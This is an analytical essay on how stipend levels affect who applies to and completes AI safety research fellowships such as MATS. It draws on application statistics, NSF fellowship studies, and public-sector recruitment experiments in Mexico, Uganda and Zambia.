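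Paying people to read moral arguments is awkward, and so is paying newcomers to take a course that tries to convince them that AI could cause a catastrophe, because critics could say that the organizers are buying agreement. Paying people to run experiments mostly avoids this problem.

SPAR is unpaid but calls itself a "research fellowship," and readers who know the word "fellowship" from academia may expect to be paid. An unpaid program can avoid this confusion by writing "unpaid" next to the weekly hours in its advertisement.

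## How pay changes who applies and who can take part

SPAR and AI Safety Camp fill their places while paying most participants nothing, so a program doesn't need a stipend to attract applicants. But a stipend may lead more people, and different people, to apply, and it may allow more of those who get an offer to accept it.

A higher stipend can attract more applicants, change who applies, or let more people accept an offer, and any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a program with 50 places and 1,000 applicants raises its stipend. If 1,300 people then apply, with the same backgrounds as before, the organizer can be slightly more selective, but 300 more people will be rejected after spending several hours on an application. If the total stays at 1,000 but now includes 100 engineers who wouldn't have applied at the old stipend, the cohort could change a lot. If the same 1,000 people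 apply, the raise might still let five people accept who would otherwise have kept their jobs.

| Effect | Data that would show it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More people apply | Applications per round before and after a change in pay | Interest in AI safety changes at the same time |
| Different people apply | Applicants' jobs, income, savings and family situation before and after | Applicants may not want to answer questions about money |
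| More people can accept | Offers declined, with reasons | Each round has only a few refusals |

### What MATS's application numbers show

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% of those who entered the first stage in summer 2025.

During this period MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. If pay were the main influence on applications, the cut should have made it easier to get in. Other causes, such as MATS's reputation and growing interest in AI, must have mattered more. (The cut may still have had an effect, since applications might have grown even faster at $40.)

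Acceptance rates are a poor measure of demand because they also depend on the number of places and on who counts as an applicant. The rate for summer 2025 was about 7%, counting only people who completed every stage. The number of completed applications, which MATS reports in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, is a more useful measure.

| Round | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
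|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Both winter rounds drew fewer applications than the preceding summer round, probably because students are free in summer. An organizer who raised pay for a summer round and compared it with the previous winter would therefore overestimate the raise's effect on applications.

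Applications to MATS nearly doubled between summer 2024 and summer 2026, but higher pay explains little of the increase. MATS paid only about 4% more a week for summer 2026 than for winter 2023–24. Some people also appear in the totals more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before.

It isn't clear that a bigger pool gives MATS better fellows. In an overview of its selection process, MATS (2026) reported that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, while the number of applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. Mentors may have become stricter as fellows improved, so the ratings could hide some progress. But extra applicants might not help much if MATS can't reliably identify the best ones. The information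 it had from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

The figures don't cover the third effect. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 126 received offers and 63 were waitlisted, but it doesn't report how many declined. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, so six people could have declined, or thirty could have declined and people from the waitlist taken most of their places.

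### Evidence from US science fellowships

The closest evidence on how pay affects applications comes from outside AI safety. *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman, Chang and Chiang, 2009) studied the Graduate Research Fellowship, through which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, funds three years of research training for promising graduate students.

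The NSF changed the stipend in large, irregular steps. It paid $3,900 a year in 1979 and $14,000 in 1991, added only $1,000 over the next eight years, and then doubled the stipend to $30,000 by 2005. Freeman and colleagues treated these changes as policy decisions that didn't depend on the previous year's job market. They compared the number of applicants in nine fields each year from 1969 to 2004 with the stipend's value relative to young college graduates' earnings. They allowed for the number of new graduates and each field's long-term trend, and in most versions for unemployment too.

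A 10% higher stipend was associated with 8% to 10% more applications. A rise of one percentage point in graduate unemployment went with about the same increase.

The mix of applicants also changed. When the stipend was 10% higher, there were about 12% more applicants with top quantitative scores on the GRE, the standard graduate admissions test, and about 13% more with top verbal scores. The number with top college grades rose by only 4.5%. Because the NSF could choose from more high scorers, the winners' average scores rose by about 3 points on each part, which is scored from 200 to 800. Their average grades did not change.

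Three points is very little, since applicants' scores had a standard deviation of about 100. Even a stipend a third higher would have changed the average winner's score by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Freeman and colleagues also estimated what the NSF could have done with another $10 million a year in 2004, when it gave 1,020 awards.

| Use of the extra $10 million | Additional awards | Increase in stipend | Change in winners' average quantitative score | Change in winners' average verbal score |
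|---|---|---|---|---|
| More awards | 333 | None | −1.2 | −7.1 |
| Higher stipends | None | 33% | +8.2 | +10.0 |
| Half on each | 146 | 14% | +3.3 | +0.7 |

On these numbers, I would choose more awards. The NSF could have supported a third more students with almost no drop in average scores, while the higher stipend would have led to an improvement that few supervisors would notice. An AI safety program that is short of mentors might still prefer higher stipends.

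The comparison has other limits. The NSF pays the same stipend in every field, so the study's 324 observations contain only a few large changes in pay, and other events at the same time might have affected the results. Verbal scores, for example, kept falling in the early 2000s while the stipend rose quickly. Many of the additional applicants had probably planned to go to graduate school anyway and only had to fill in a form to compete for more money, whereas an engineer who applies to MATS may have to leave a job to take part. The NSF fellowship was also closed to most foreigners, who are an important part of the applicant pool for AI safety programs.

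Test scores may also be poor predictors of who will do good research. MATS used CodeSignal, a general coding test, in several rounds. The scores predicted which applicants got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. That is partly expected, because most people with low scores weren't admitted. If a higher stipend mainly attracts people who do well on tests, a program could look more selective without producing better research.

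### What different applicants give up

About a fifth of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort would otherwise have worked at a tech company outside alignment. One mentioned "a regular software development job." Another would probably have looked for a research engineering job at an AI lab, but said this may not have been realistic.

The income that fellows give up by joining varies widely. A software developer who earns $150,000 a year gives up about $34,600 in 12 weeks. The winter 2027 stipend of $19,200 reduces the loss to $15,400, not counting the free room. With the summer 2026 stipend of $15,000, the loss would have been $19,600, so the raise cut it by about a fifth. Someone who would otherwise have done unfunded research gives up no income and gains the whole stipend.

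The organizers of a fellowship with an acceptance rate of about 3.5% published a calculator to help people decide whether to apply. It multiplies the chance of getting in by the benefit of taking part, subtracts the value of the time spent on the application, and adds £10 for what people learn by applying. The benefit is the stipend plus whatever the applicant thinks the experience is worth, minus the income they would otherwise have had.

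In one of the organizers' examples, a professional would give up £16,000 in earnings to take part, values the experience at £10,000 and has a 10% chance of getting in. Applying takes three hours, which the professional values at £180 in total. The expected value of applying is minus £20 with a stipend of £7,500, and £180 with the £9,500 that the program pays senior fellows.

The other example is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting in, who would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings and values the experience at £8,000. The application would take £80 worth of their time. Applying is worth £180 to them with the £7,500 stipend and still worth £30 with no stipend, so an extra £2,000 changes the professional's decision but not the student's.

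The calculator treats every pound as equally valuable, as its organizers point out. Pay matters to the professional because they would give up income to take part, while the undergraduate might value the experience highly but not have enough savings to pay rent without a stipend.

### People without savings or family money

AI safety programs don't seem to publish figures on class background, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Holford (2017), in *Access to and Returns from Unpaid Graduate Internships*, used a national survey of people who graduated from English and Welsh universities between 2005 and 2011. The survey asked what they were doing six months after graduation, and about 80% answered. Holford identified 8,661 unpaid interns, slightly under 1% of the graduates.

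The unpaid interns came from richer families than graduates in paid work. About 54% had parents in managerial or professional jobs, compared with 47% of those in paid work, and 18.5% had gone to private school, compared with 11.7%. After Holford allowed for differences in subject, degree result, university and other characteristics, graduates with parents in managerial or professional jobs were still about 20% more likely to be in an unpaid internship, relative to the chance of being unemployed, traveling or otherwise out of paid work and study.

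But some disadvantaged groups were also more likely to take unpaid internships. The same measure was twice as high for Black graduates as for white graduates, and about 9% higher for graduates with a disability. Holford argues that some graduates take an unpaid internship because they can afford to, and others because they can't find a paid job. An unpaid fellowship might likewise attract people with family money and people with few other options, but miss those in between who have a decent job and no savings.

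The study applies well to full-time unpaid programs but less well to SPAR, whose participants can keep a job. It also covered interns in many fields, and the class difference may be smaller in science. Among science graduates in the same national survey, 58% of those in unpaid work of any kind came from managerial or professional families, compared with 54% of those in paid work.

A more recent survey suggests that paying interns would only partly solve the problem. *Unpaid and Underpaid Internships* (Holt-White and Cullinane, 2025) reported on British graduates aged 21 to 29, surveyed in December 2024 for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity. Among unpaid interns, 40% relied on money from their parents, up from 26% in 2018. One would expect this if unpaid work excludes people without family support.

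However, the class difference is proportionally larger for paid internships. In the survey, 55% of middle-class graduates and 36% of working-class graduates had done an internship, and 37% and 28% had done one that was unpaid or paid less than the minimum wage. By subtraction, about 18% of middle-class graduates and 8% of working-class graduates had done only internships that paid at least the minimum wage, a difference that low pay can't explain.

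Connections are one likely reason, since interns found only about one in ten internships through an open advertisement. AI safety programs do better because they usually let anyone apply, but connections may still help. In MATS's selection data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted success better than any other type of reference. An applicant who works two jobs during college has less time to meet such people, and a higher stipend at MATS comes too late to change that. Paid part-time research earlier might help more.

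People without savings also face uncertain income for longer than one program lasts. A researcher reviewed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Someone who needs two fellowships to enter the field has to be able to support themselves in the months between them.

### Parents and carers

Programs publish even less about parents than about social class. In winter 2023–24, five of MATS's 63 fellows were fully remote, but the program's retrospective doesn't report whether any of them were remote because of children or other relatives.

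Higher pay may not remove the main obstacle for parents. The increase from $15,000 to $19,200 adds about $1,500 a month, which may not cover full-time childcare in Berkeley. Even a parent who could afford childcare there might not want to take a child out of school for 12 weeks, or leave a partner alone with the children. One commenter in a discussion about recruiting experienced people said family commitments can stop someone from joining no matter how committed they are to the field.

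An organizer can tell these obstacles apart by asking people which change would let them accept a place: a higher stipend, a childcare grant, shorter hours or remote work. If most parents choose remote work, a higher stipend won't enable them to take part.

### Mid-career professionals

Experienced people usually lose the most income during a fellowship, but uncertainty about finding work afterward may deter them more. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers because established professionals have to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no guarantee of a stable job afterward.

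Uncertainty about finding work afterward can cost more than the pay cut. The developer on $150,000 loses about $15,400 during MATS. If they also have a 50% chance of spending the next three months looking for work without income, their expected loss grows by $18,750. Raising the stipend by $4,200 would cover less than a quarter of that $18,750. An employer who agrees to hold the job open removes much of it without a higher stipend.

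The writer proposes instead finding people through their track record, inviting them to a short workshop, and then offering a grant to those who decide to change careers. The organizers of an event called Praxis tried the first part of this by looking up the best debaters of the past decade and inviting them to two days of talks, with no application process. They are now helping interested participants apply for jobs and programs, but it is too early to know how many will move into AI safety. Professionals lose almost no income by attending for a weekend, so they can find out whether they're interested before giving up a salary.

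Some evidence suggests that applicants to MATS have become more educated without a large increase in pay. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. (These figures come from MATS's table, but its written summary describes the opposite trend.) The doctoral share then drops to 8% for summer 2026, but this is probably a problem with the data, because the percentages for that round add up to only 75%. Education is also a weak measure of career stage, since a doctoral student may never have had a full-time job and a senior engineer may have only a bachelor's degree.

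### Applicants from low-income countries

Many people in poorer countries mainly lack training places they can take up. The fellowship that ran in Cape Town in early 2026 accepted about 1% of applicants, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. It had 10 fellows, which implies about 1,000 applicants. MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants for summer 2026.

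The Cape Town program attracted that many applicants even though it paid much less than MATS, so extra places would probably widen access more than a higher stipend would. But the number doesn't show how many applicants lived in Africa or how many could have taken part without pay.

Figures on nationality are scarce. One research fellowship that covered several cause areas accepted 31 people, 5% of its applicants. Ten came from the United States and nine from Britain, and no other country had more than two. The stipend could explain some of this, but so could visas, language, time zones and where the organizers advertised. An organizer would need to know the nationalities of applicants as well as fellows to tell whether people from other countries didn't apply, didn't get in or couldn't accept.

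A stipend that looks modest in London can exceed a local salary in a poorer country. A remote fellow there may care more about a reliable internet connection or a bank that accepts foreign payments than about another $100 a week. For a fellow who has to move, visas and up-front costs can matter more than the size of the stipend.

### Gender

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives figures on gender for four rounds. The table shows the share of women among applicants who stated their gender, and the shares of women and of men who met the mentors' standard for admission.

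| Round | Women among applicants | Women who met the standard | Men who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Across all four rounds, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the standard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Men outnumber women at MATS mainly because more men apply. However, about 41% of applicants aren't in these figures, and the true shares could be different if women were more or less likely than men to answer the question.

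The share of women rose by seven percentage points while MATS's stipend hardly changed, so pay probably wasn't the cause. The choice of research topics may matter more. In earlier data on 719 MATS applicants, interest skewed most toward women in AI governance and most toward men in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A program that adds policy projects might therefore attract more women without changing its stipend.

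About 60% of the unpaid interns in Holford's data were women, so there is also little reason to think that low pay in itself keeps women away. Some of them may have had no paid alternative, so this is a weak argument for paying less.

### How organizers could find out more

#### Asking people who decline

The easiest step is to follow up with everyone who turns down an offer. Alumni surveys don't reach these people, and there are few enough of them to contact individually. If 10% decline, a program that makes 126 offers would have about 13 people to call.

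The caller should ask what the person chose instead, and why, before mentioning money. If asked "Was the stipend too low?", people may say yes because it is an easy excuse. The caller can then ask what the lowest stipend they would have accepted was, and whether housing, a later start or remote work would have changed their mind. Someone who hopes to reapply may be cautious, so it helps if the caller has no role in selection and says so.

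#### Following up unfinished applications

The acceptance rates for summer 2025 suggest how many people start an application without finishing it. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows. If that was 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 2,300 people entered the first stage, and 1,454 completed the process. MATS may have rejected some of the other 800 or so before they finished, but others probably chose to stop.

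Applicants who stopped partway could have done so for reasons unrelated to pay, such as the time required. The winter 2027 application took a few hours, according to MATS, and included two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who reached the coding assessment needed another three to five hours.

A program can tell apart the reasons people abandon an application if it collects email addresses and shows the stipend on the first page of the form, records where each person stops, and emails them one question asking why. If many people with full-time jobs leave at the page that describes the stipend and dates, pay or timing is the likely cause. If they leave at the coding test, a shorter test would be a cheaper remedy than a higher stipend.

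People who see the stipend online but never start an application will still be missing from the data. An organizer could reach them by surveying a group it wants to recruit, such as engineers who attended an AI safety talk, whether or not they applied.

#### Comparing rounds with different stipends

The MATS stipend for summer 2027 is $19,200, according to MATS, up from $15,000 for summer 2026, so the program will soon be able to compare applications before and after a raise. If applicants respond as NSF fellowship applicants did, the 28% raise should bring in 21% to 28% more applications, or about 460 to 620 more than the 2,210 for summer 2026.

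The total number of applications isn't enough to show whether higher pay attracted more applicants. Applications for the MATS summer round grew by 23% in one year and 52% in the next without a comparable raise in the stipend. MATS has also doubled its advertised compute budget from $12,000 to $24,000, which might attract applicants too. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year, so some people who would have waited for summer may apply to another round.

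The mix of applicants could be more informative than the total number, because general interest in AI should bring in both students and people with jobs, while a raise should matter more to people who would give up a salary. Suppose 20% of 2,200 applicants had full-time jobs in summer 2026. A rise to 23% in a round of the same size would be larger than chance would usually produce. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, so MATS still has time to add a question about current income.

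An experiment within a single round would give a clearer answer. An organizer can run one by varying the advertising rather than the stipend, since paying fellows different amounts for the same work would be unfair, and they would soon find out. A random half of a mailing list sees the stipend in the subject line, and the other half sees it only in the body of the email. This would measure the effect of advertising the pay, which is smaller than the effect of the pay itself but costs almost nothing to test.

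An organizer with a small fund for moving costs could distribute it by lottery among people with offers to test whether the money helps them accept. This is easiest to defend if the fund can't cover everyone. As with a lottery for stipends, one round would rarely settle the question, because with 63 people in each group, even a fall in refusals from 15% to 5% could be due to chance. Several programs would have to run the same lottery and combine their results.

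## Whether generous stipends attract people who come for the money

A stipend increase that lets an engineer leave a job can also attract people who join mainly for the pay or the career benefit and care little about preventing harm from AI. They do harm only if the program selects them over more committed people and they then do worse work or leave for something unrelated. A fellow who comes for the money but writes a good paper on monitoring AI systems and then takes a safety job has met the program's goals.

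Suppose a program with 60 places has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them mercenary, and a higher stipend attracts 300 more. All are equally skilled, and the program picks at random from those who pass a screen for motivation. A weak screen passes 80% of committed applicants and 40% of mercenary ones, while a strong screen passes 80% and 10%. The table shows the mercenary share of the cohort.

| Screen for motivation | Before the raise | After, if all 300 newcomers are mercenary | After, if 150 of them are |
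|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (6 fellows) | 31% (18 fellows) | 19% (12 fellows) |
| Weak | 5% (3 fellows) | 18% (11 fellows) | 11% (6 fellows) |
| Strong | 1% (1 fellow) | 5% (3 fellows) | 3% (2 fellows) |

Without a screen, the raise could lead to 12 fewer places going to committed people. A strong screen would reduce that number to about two.

Assuming equal skill is optimistic, because higher pay may attract people who are more employable than average. If mercenary applicants were twice as likely as committed ones to pass a skills test, they would get 31% of the places in the worst case, even with the weak screen. Strict selection on skill can therefore undo the effect of screening for motivation.

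No AI safety program appears to publish an estimate of how many applicants come mainly for money, so all these inputs are guesses. But it is possible to work out who would gain financially from taking part. The developer earning $150,000 a year would lose income at MATS, so a developer who only wanted money would keep their job. Anthropic's January rate, however, is 60% higher than that salary. For a student, $1,600 a week and a free room may be better than any summer job.

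The jobs that may follow a fellowship can matter more than the stipend. If a fellowship raises someone's chance of getting a job by five percentage points, and that job pays $100,000 a year more than they would otherwise earn, the fellowship adds $5,000 to their expected pay in the first year alone. By comparison, MATS raised its stipend by $4,200 between summer 2026 and winter 2027.

### The argument over who gets into MATS

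In late 2025, Ryan Kidd wrote on LessWrong that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended against funding AI Safety Camp, replied that the median participant had clearly been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a MATS program, half of the people couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He said they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they would contribute less to the field.

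Habryka blamed selection pressure. Research jobs at AI companies are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, and MATS is a way into them, so people who want those jobs have good reason to learn what MATS's selectors look for. The companies also have more money than anyone else in the field, which encourages training programs to favor the skills they hire for.

Kidd replied that acceptance rates had fallen while mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had all improved. Habryka thought the falling acceptance rates only confirmed that more people were trying to get past the selectors. Based on personal experience, Kidd also thought "half" was wrong. Kidd attributed what Habryka had noticed to MATS's move from theoretical toward experimental research, which meant fellows spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents. Kidd considers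 this a good thing. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows mostly preferred the seminars.

Kidd and Habryka disagree partly about what makes a good fellow. Many MATS mentors want people who can run experiments well, and Kidd is happy to find them, though he expects mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some of the experimental work. Habryka wants people who understand the problem well enough to choose their own direction, and worries that the others will follow jobs and status. One MATS mentor in the discussion cared less whether researchers worry about existential risk than whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and found most projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow.

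The available measurements don't settle the dispute. MATS reported nearly flat mentor ratings from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, which show neither the steady improvement Kidd described nor a decline. Habryka also objected to the ratings themselves, because if more mentors now want machine learning skill, ratings can go up while understanding of the risks goes down.

Mentors rate fellows separately on mission alignment, but those ratings tend to rise and fall with the ratings for research skill. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments probably also rates that fellow higher on mission alignment.

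A former fellow who attended in summer 2023 and summer 2025 partly agreed with Habryka. Some people in the later cohort didn't seem to have thought about existential risk at all, but most were very concerned. The fellow guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier cohort had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones.

Stipends hardly come up in the exchange, and they are an unlikely cause of the decline Habryka described, because it happened after MATS had cut its stipend and before it returned to the old rate. Another commenter's simpler explanation was that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few rounds, so later and larger cohorts were bound to contain fewer of them.

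#### Whether motive matters if the work is good

In a later discussion of MATS's recruitment, one commenter argued that someone who doesn't care about existential risk can still do work that reduces it, for example by building software tools for safety researchers. People without that concern may be motivated by curiosity or professional pride, and aren't necessarily trying to earn as much money as possible.

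The opposing argument was that pride and curiosity are easier to satisfy by building more powerful AI. A training program has little control over people once they leave, so choosing people with the right motives is its best way to influence what they do later.

Each argument seems right about a different kind of fellow. A mentor who has already designed a project can check whether the fellow's code works, so the fellow's reasons for writing it don't matter much. A fellow who goes on to choose projects, advise a government or start an organization will make many decisions that nobody checks. Organizers who mostly train fellows of this second kind have more reason to worry about a high stipend.

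#### Whether newer programs attract more committed people

An organizer of Pivotal's first fellowship, who had also attended ARENA's first cohort, suggested that new programs attract people who trust the community and like taking risks on new projects. Established programs also attract applicants who care about a program's reputation. The organizer thought that willingness to join a new program might loosely correlate with later success in AI safety, and asked for someone to check this against data from several fellowships.

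The idea is based on two programs that the organizer saw from the inside. Even if it is right, a successful program loses the benefit as it becomes well known. The idea still gives funders a reason to support new programs as well as larger cohorts at MATS, because a new program could pay a normal stipend and attract few people who want a famous name on their résumé.

### Three experiments on pay and motivation

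Economists have tested the same worry with field experiments in which recruiters randomly vary the terms they offer or advertise to real job seekers. The three best known come from public services in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, and their results don't all agree.

#### Mexico

According to EDI's *State of Science State Capacity* (2018), the Mexican government approached Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in 2011 about a development program it was launching. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) reports that recruiters announced different salaries at different sites, assigned at random, and gave applicants exams that measured intelligence, personality and motivation. The recruiters then made job offers at random, which allowed the researchers to study who accepted as well as who applied.

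Higher salaries attracted more able applicants, who had higher IQ scores and were more inclined toward public sector work. The researchers found no sign that higher pay drew less motivated people. Higher offers also made applicants more likely to accept. The estimated elasticity of labor supply was about 2, which means that a 10% higher wage would bring in about 20% more workers. Applicants were less likely to accept jobs in distant or worse-off municipalities, but higher pay reduced this reluctance.

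A weakness of the motivation measure is that people taking an exam to get a job have a reason to look public-spirited, and those who most want the higher salary may try hardest to do so.

#### Uganda

Deserranno (2019) got a more worrying result in *Financial Incentives as Signals*. BRAC, a large development nonprofit, was recruiting women as community health promoters, a new position that candidates knew little about. The experiment varied the monthly earnings that candidates were led to expect.

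The recruitment ran through 315 newly formed microfinance groups between August and October 2012. In one part of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, 6,845 women gave their impressions of the job. The other part tracked which of 4,863 potential applicants applied. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy.

But the women took higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community, and those with the strongest social motives became less likely to apply. According to a summary from BRAC's research institute, this effect was 13 percentage points. This hurt BRAC because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

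#### Zambia

The experiment in Zambia concerned careers, not pay. Bandiera, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that an official had asked whether putting health workers on the ministry's career ladder would attract "people with less sense of community".

Zambia's government was recruiting for a new community health position across the country. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an early version of the study, explains that recruitment materials stressed benefits to the community in some districts and career prospects in others. IPA's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia* gives the sample as 1,585 applicants in 48 districts.

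Everyone hired had the same career prospects, whichever recruitment materials they had seen. Any difference in their later performance should therefore come from who applied, not from how hard the incentive made them work. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) report that workers recruited with the career message made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children in their areas fell by five percentage points.

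The official's worry was partly justified. The published version of the study, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020), reports that the career message attracted applicants who were less prosocial, meaning less inclined to help others, but only among the less talented. The more talented applicants it attracted were just as prosocial as those in the other districts, and they were the ones who got the jobs. Ashraf and colleagues put the resulting fall in child malnutrition at 25%.

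That is a large effect for a change in recruitment materials, but the position itself was a large change, since two new workers more than doubled the health staff in an average community.

### Why the results differ, and which setting a fellowship resembles

The results in Uganda and Zambia probably differ largely because recruiters in Zambia had more choice. Higher advertised pay helped BRAC fill some vacancies in Uganda that would otherwise have stayed empty, so it probably had to take most applicants, including the less motivated ones. In Zambia, recruiters could turn down the weaker applicants, who were also the ones with weaker social motives.

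The Ugandan women also had little besides the pay to judge the job by. People who already know what a job involves have less reason to infer its purpose from the salary, so this effect should fade as the job becomes familiar.

MATS is closer to the Zambian case on both counts, because it rejects the great majority of its applicants and anyone can read its fellows' papers to see what they do. A new program with only six suitable applicants is closer to the Ugandan case, because rejecting two of them for seeming too interested in the money would leave too few.

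Applicants may also differ in how they interpret a stipend. The MATS alumnus took the pay as evidence of a serious program, which is nearly the opposite of what the women in Uganda concluded. A stipend of $1,600 a week probably looks like money to live on, while $4,615 a week from a company that builds AI may look more like a recruitment offer.

A fellowship differs from all three jobs in that ambitious AI safety fellows can often earn more by leaving for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. An ambitious Zambian health worker could rise within the health ministry and keep working on health. The Zambian result suggests that career-minded fellows may do excellent work during the program, but it is less reassuring about what they do in the next five years. The Ugandan finding that less socially motivated recruits left sooner is more relevant to that question.

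The experiments also didn't include people who could choose between several well-paid technical jobs. So for a competitive program, their results support a moderate stipend more clearly than one above what many applicants could earn elsewhere.

### What alumni do afterward

If a program admits many people who come for the money, some of them should later take jobs that are unrelated to AI safety or harmful. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% through independent research. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

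Two others reported capabilities work but answered too late for the main statistics. Including them would raise the share to 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

The larger problem is the response rate of 46%. About 85 alumni didn't answer, and people who have left the field have less reason to fill out a survey from their old program. If 10% of the alumni who didn't answer worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 6%.

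Newer figures are less favorable. Someone at MATS later wrote that its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, compared with about 35 to 1 in the 2024 survey. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, since the newer data come from following alumni over time and may include people who didn't answer the survey, but 8 to 1 is probably more accurate.

The researcher who reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This estimate covers more programs and doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but it was made quickly, and some of those people may work in policy or security.

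MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The results are hard to use. In MATS's published table, 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization and 50% to 100% at a leading AI company, so the two categories must share many respondents. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organizations than the table does. MATS is now hiring someone to track outcomes, and the job posting, *Impact Analyst*, describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

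#### Why a job title doesn't reveal a motive

Someone deeply worried about AI and someone who wants a high salary might both join an AI company's safety team, where the pay is the same and the work may be too. An alumnus who does safety research on short grants has given up more, so that choice is better evidence of their motive, but it may also mean that no company made them an offer.

Taking a capabilities job is also ambiguous evidence that someone came for the money. They may have arrived fully committed to safety and then changed their mind, or run out of money before finding a safety job. Workshops can also backfire without a generous stipend. In the LessWrong discussion, a former helper at workshops on AI risk recalled a participant who became convinced that the subject mattered, left a job outside machine learning a few months later, and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

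People also disagree about how much these departures matter. The person who gave the 8 to 1 ratio thinks safety research is so neglected that one typical new safety researcher could make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers. On that view, even a program with many participants who came for the money does more good than harm. Others in that discussion were much less sure, partly because some safety research also makes AI systems more useful and so speeds up their development.

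MATS already has better evidence on the link between money and later careers. Its 2024 survey asked the same alumni what they were working on and whether they would have come without a stipend. If the 30% who would have come for free were much more likely to stay in alignment, that would support the worry that stipends attract people who come for the money. But with 22 people in one group and 50 in the other, even a difference between 91% and 72% could be due to chance. A difference could also reflect savings rather than motives, since people with savings can afford both to come for free and to stay in a badly paid field.

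### Screening for motivation

Some people who would come for the money will decide not to apply if a program is open about its purpose. MATS tells people whose main goals are different to reconsider applying, and calls it "a feature and not a bug" that some very capable people decide against the program. The former fellow who attended twice wanted MATS to also state on its website that AI could kill everyone. This is easy to try, but it might also put off skeptical people who would have become concerned during the program.

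For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank several risks from AI and scored how closely their answers matched its own ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' lists of the applicants they wanted. Mentors listed 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

A listed applicant outscored an unlisted one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, the number of AI safety courses and programs an applicant had been involved in gave 52.5%, barely better than chance. Someone who collects fellowships for their résumé can easily look more engaged than someone who has spent two years on one difficult question.

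The ranking question adds little to what MATS knows from measures of skill. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the question improved the prediction of who got onto a mentor's list from about 68% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance.

These figures also don't directly measure motive. The question tests whether applicants know which risks MATS considers most important, and someone interested mainly in the money can learn that quickly. A thoughtful person who disagrees with MATS's ranking would get a low score. Mentors' lists are an imperfect standard too, since mentors may choose the people who can help most with a project.

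Written statements have a similar problem. Medical school applicants, for example, rarely write that they want the salary. In *A qualitative analysis of statements on motivation of applicants for medical school*, 75.4% of selected applicants and 74.9% of rejected applicants expressed internal motives, such as an interest in medicine. External motives appeared in 16.9% of selected applicants' statements and 11.0% of rejected applicants' statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

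The former fellow also proposed a short test, without internet access or help from AI, on questions such as why a trained AI system might seek power. This would at least be harder to fake than an essay, but a conversation would be better because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and give credit for a good argument against the standard view. Interviewing 200 finalists for fifteen minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time, about a tenth of the hours one fellow spends on a 12-week program.

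#### References

A referee who has worked with an applicant can describe what the applicant did when nobody was offering money or credit. Only 250 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had a referee at an AI safety organization. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors listed 19.6% of the applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of the rest.

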